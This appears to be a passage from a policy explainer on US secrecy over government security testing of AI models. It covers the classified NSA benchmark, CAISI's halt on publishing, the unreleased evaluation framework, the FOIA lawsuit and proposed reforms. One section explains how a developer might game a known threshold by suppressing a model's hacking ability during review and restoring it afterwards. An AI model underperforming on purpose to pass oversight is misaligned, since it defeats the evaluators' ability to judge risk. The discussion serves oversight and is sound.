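The order doesn't apply to compute or capability figures that companies have already published. It makes a government test secret, and officials have also classified the threshold. It doesn't require anyone to publish the test results, but it doesn't forbid officials from sharing them either. Officials must follow existing law in carrying out the order, and ordinary classification law doesn't cover a score that a company produced at its own expense. The confidentiality and nondisclosure terms in section 3(b) protect models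 that companies lend to the government. A company might also have to promise not to repeat what officials tell it about the secret test, but it could still publish results from its own tests.

None of the later or related measures described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would withdraw published figures either. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June, covers security agencies' use of AI and the protection of data centres. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets out rules on transparency, assessment and security testing. Michelle De Mooy, the AI policy consultant who wrote about the shutdown of Anthropic's models, also describes an AI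 Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. These bills would mostly make developers or officials disclose more. A classified directive could differ, but it couldn't give the government a power over private publishers that Congress hasn't granted.

The order could still affect what companies publish. De Mooy suggests that a company might want to announce that its model had completed the government's security review. Customers would probably find this reassuring, but they couldn't find out what the test covered or how close the model came to the threshold. Such a vague claim would be worse for readers than an ordinary benchmark score, which others can at least try to reproduce.

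### When CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times also carried the article, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman defended Cairncross's work but did not directly address the instruction. CAISI continued to test models for other agencies.

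Security may not have been the only motive. According to the same article, some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing, and that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had spoken to the administration about preserving CAISI's powers. Outsiders can't tell how much of the halt came from fear of foreign adversaries and how much from competition between offices.

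Other accounts differ on how complete the halt was and how long it lasted. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* dates it to June without mentioning exceptions. But NIST's page on the unit, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so CAISI must have finished the assessment at least a week after the Journal's report. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

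In his letter of 13 August, Khanna cites the Kimi K3 assessment on NIST's website, but also asks why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessment reports. He complains more specifically that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly left out censorship and propaganda. Under the administration's own 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate". That wording gave officials some discretion but doesn't explain why they would stop.

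In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research. Taken literally, this is slightly overstated, because by mid-November NIST was listing new guidance from the unit on preparing for AI incidents. AP also writes that Congress began asking in August about the missing reports, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had already raised the reported instruction on 26 June (Budd (2026)).

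The accounts are consistent if the June instruction was partial or if officials allowed exceptions. On that reading, CAISI published less from June, continued to assess Chinese models in public at least into July, and was saying little about test results by November. The exceptions all concerned Chinese models. American officials have an obvious reason to publicise a rival's weaknesses, and secrecy would protect less because Chinese developers often release their models for download. This reading is an inference, since nobody has published the instruction itself.

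No law required CAISI's earlier openness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements that gave NIST access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. When officials decided to end that openness, no company or member of the public could cite a promise they had broken.

Members of both parties still objected. Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports helped developers and other testing organisations, and that its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI had published its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive hacking, so Khanna could cite it publicly when he asked the Commerce Department how it planned to prevent incidents.

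### An unclassified framework that nobody can read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the testing process and the voluntary arrangement for companies. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself isn't. The White House had decided not to publish it.

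OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models the government is most likely to test, had reviewed a draft, so they knew something about rules that smaller developers and customers had to guess at. The next day five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chair of the intelligence committee, wrote to the administration about its opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

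The difference between "classified" and "unpublished" matters in court. An agency can refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for properly classified records. To withhold an unclassified record, it needs another ground, such as the exemption that protects internal discussion before a decision. That exemption generally covers drafts and advice better than a finished policy that officials are applying.

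Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to get it. In September the White House's science and technology office released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows the first twenty, which are mostly solid grey. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, learned little from the whole set except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

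Readers can't tell from the blank pages whether the redactions were justified. Some of the text may have been internal advice that the law lets officials withhold. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy would allow corruption as well as mistakes that outsiders might have caught. She expected to agree on a timetable for further releases soon.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government later declined to produce key documents about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads. By early November, the lawsuit had established who discussed the framework but not what it contains. The Pentagon's reversal over its old missile numbers showed that such a refusal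 may not last, but a judge or a more senior official would probably have to intervene.

### The renamed unit and the Super Intelligence Force

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still had no permanent director. Collin Burns, its first director of the year, served for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

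Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that the White House might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought a closer connection to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

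The renamed unit is still officially tasked with "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and with comparing American and foreign systems. The tasks listed on its page do not include publishing the results. An unclassified evaluation can stay private indefinitely, as the unclassified framework has.

In the autumn, Trump also formed a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that appointing Clayton and a senior Pentagon official pushes decisions about model safety towards secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The force has 120 days from its formation to make recommendations, so they aren't due until early 2027. It is not yet known whether it will recommend publishing more test results, fewer or none.

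### The case for a secret test

A good public test of hacking ability could help attackers. Such a test consists of specific tasks, like finding a hidden flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and some of those flaws may exist in software that Americans still use. An attacker who read the tasks would learn which flaws and methods the government knows about, and could then concentrate on others.

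Developers also have reasons to want the tasks. A company could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, as happened with the public problems in SWE-bench Verified. A company that knew the threshold might also be tempted to limit its model's hacking ability until the model scored just below the threshold, then restore the ability with a little more training after the review.

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, accepts the first of these arguments in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), though she is otherwise critical of the order. She writes that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

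The argument for secrecy is strong for the tasks and somewhat weaker for the threshold, but it gives little support for hiding every result. CAISI's report on V4 shows that a government can publish scores while keeping the tasks private. It included PortBench scores for three American models and one Chinese model, but not the tasks themselves. Readers can see from V4's score of 44% that it is weaker than GPT-5.5 at rewriting programs, without learning how to pass the test.

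Some results would need more care. If the government published a separate score for each type of attack, an adversary could see which types were missing. The government could avoid this by publishing one combined score or a broad range. Officials should also give a system's owners a chance to repair it before announcing that a model can exploit it.

### Objections to the NSA's role

Hickok's main concern is who learns the results. Companies that take part will presumably learn their own models' scores, though employees without a security clearance may not. Security staff at a power company or a hospital might never learn that a model sold to the public can break into the software they use. They could act on a warning, so withholding it harms security as well as democracy.

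She also objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She compares the order unfavourably with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where officials publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can later examine. The comparison is imperfect because those systems are compulsory and this one is voluntary, although companies may not feel safe declining to join after the shutdown of Anthropic's leading models.

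Hickok expects secrecy to hurt American companies abroad too. Foreign businesses may hesitate to depend on a model that the US government could switch off without explanation, and few foreign governments would trust an American intelligence agency's assurance that a product is secure. She offers no sales figures to support this, and a customer that needs the strongest available model may buy it anyway.

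In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu focuses on errors inside the system. The NSA's director has authority over the standard and also decides whether a model meets it. If a test is badly designed, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice. Developers, independent evaluators and journalists were able to find most of the faulty benchmarks and misleading scores of 2026 because at least part of the evidence was public.

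Liu proposes adding a second group of experts without making the test public. The Defense Department would choose assessors from the research centres it already funds, such as the MITRE Corporation's security engineering centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which are not currently public.

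Liu's proposal would probably catch more technical mistakes at a fairly low cost. It would do less for public trust, because the assessors depend on the Defense Department for funding and would report to the same officials. A laboratory that found a serious fault in the NSA's test could tell the agency, but the public might never hear about it. The proposal therefore works better alongside some public reporting than as a substitute for it.

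### What a secret review could make public

De Mooy agrees that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret. She distinguishes how the government tests a model from what the public needs to know about the process. The table shows this distinction.

| Subject | What can stay secret | What the government should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it reviews | Test tasks and detailed methods | The types of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the NSA's procedure |
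| Time limit | Nothing | A maximum length, after which the developer may release the model |
| Results | Specific technical findings | Yearly totals of models reviewed, how long reviews took and how they ended |
| Restrictions | Technical details that would create a security risk | Prompt notice that officials have restricted a model, and their reasons |
| Early access | Nothing | The criteria for choosing the organisations that get it |

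She also wants a short list of possible decisions. The government could let a release proceed, attach conditions, allow limited use, delay the release for a fixed period while it gathers evidence, or restrict the model under a named law. The developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority.

A yearly report on government reviews would reveal little. Suppose it said that the government had reviewed nine models in an average of 22 days each, cleared seven, attached conditions to one and restricted one. Congress could see whether reviews were staying within the 30-day limit, and developers could plan their next releases. An adversary would learn nothing about the evaluation tasks. Because there are so few leading developers, readers might guess which model the government had restricted, but customers would notice a missing or delayed product anyway.

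De Mooy's best evidence comes from summer 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week limited release, during which outsiders couldn't tell when the government's time limit had started or what would happen if it expired. About 100 organisations received early access, and the government hasn't published how it chose them. Early access gives a company a commercial advantage and a chance to repair its software, so its competitors have a fair interest in the selection criteria.

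The public trigger for a review is the hardest part of De Mooy's plan to design. She suggests a public threshold based on compute or capability, like those in export rules. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would let developers predict whether they faced a review, but outsiders couldn't check whether the government had reviewed every model above it, because leading companies keep their totals private. De Mooy acknowledges that developers can also stay under such a threshold or add dangerous abilities later with little extra compute. A description such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without help" would be closer to the actual risk, though companies and officials would argue about what it covers.

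She would require the agencies to notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to report, and repeated failures would send the whole arrangement back to Congress for renewal. An executive order could create some of these duties, but a statute would be more durable because the next president could cancel an order.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government also relies largely on voluntary access to leading companies' models, but its AI Security Institute publishes regularly. In May 2024 it published test results for five leading models, naming them after colours to conceal which company had made each one. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart jointly published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute also publishes Inspect, a free program for running AI tests, which CAISI used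 to evaluate DeepSeek V4.

The institute doesn't publish everything it finds, and one obvious reason to withhold results is that some details could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Companies can also end voluntary cooperation if they dislike what it publishes. Still, its record makes it harder to argue that a government must choose between access and openness. The colour names are a practical compromise when a company objects to publicity, although readers can sometimes guess the model from its score and date.

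The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out while CAISI was reportedly under instructions not to publish. The British institute doesn't need the White House's permission to publish its own work, so a partnership with it gives the public another official source. If a developer lets both institutes test the same model, the public may learn from the British institute what CAISI can't announce. This wouldn't work for the NSA's benchmark unless the Americans shared the tasks, and they would almost certainly do so only if the British kept the results secret.
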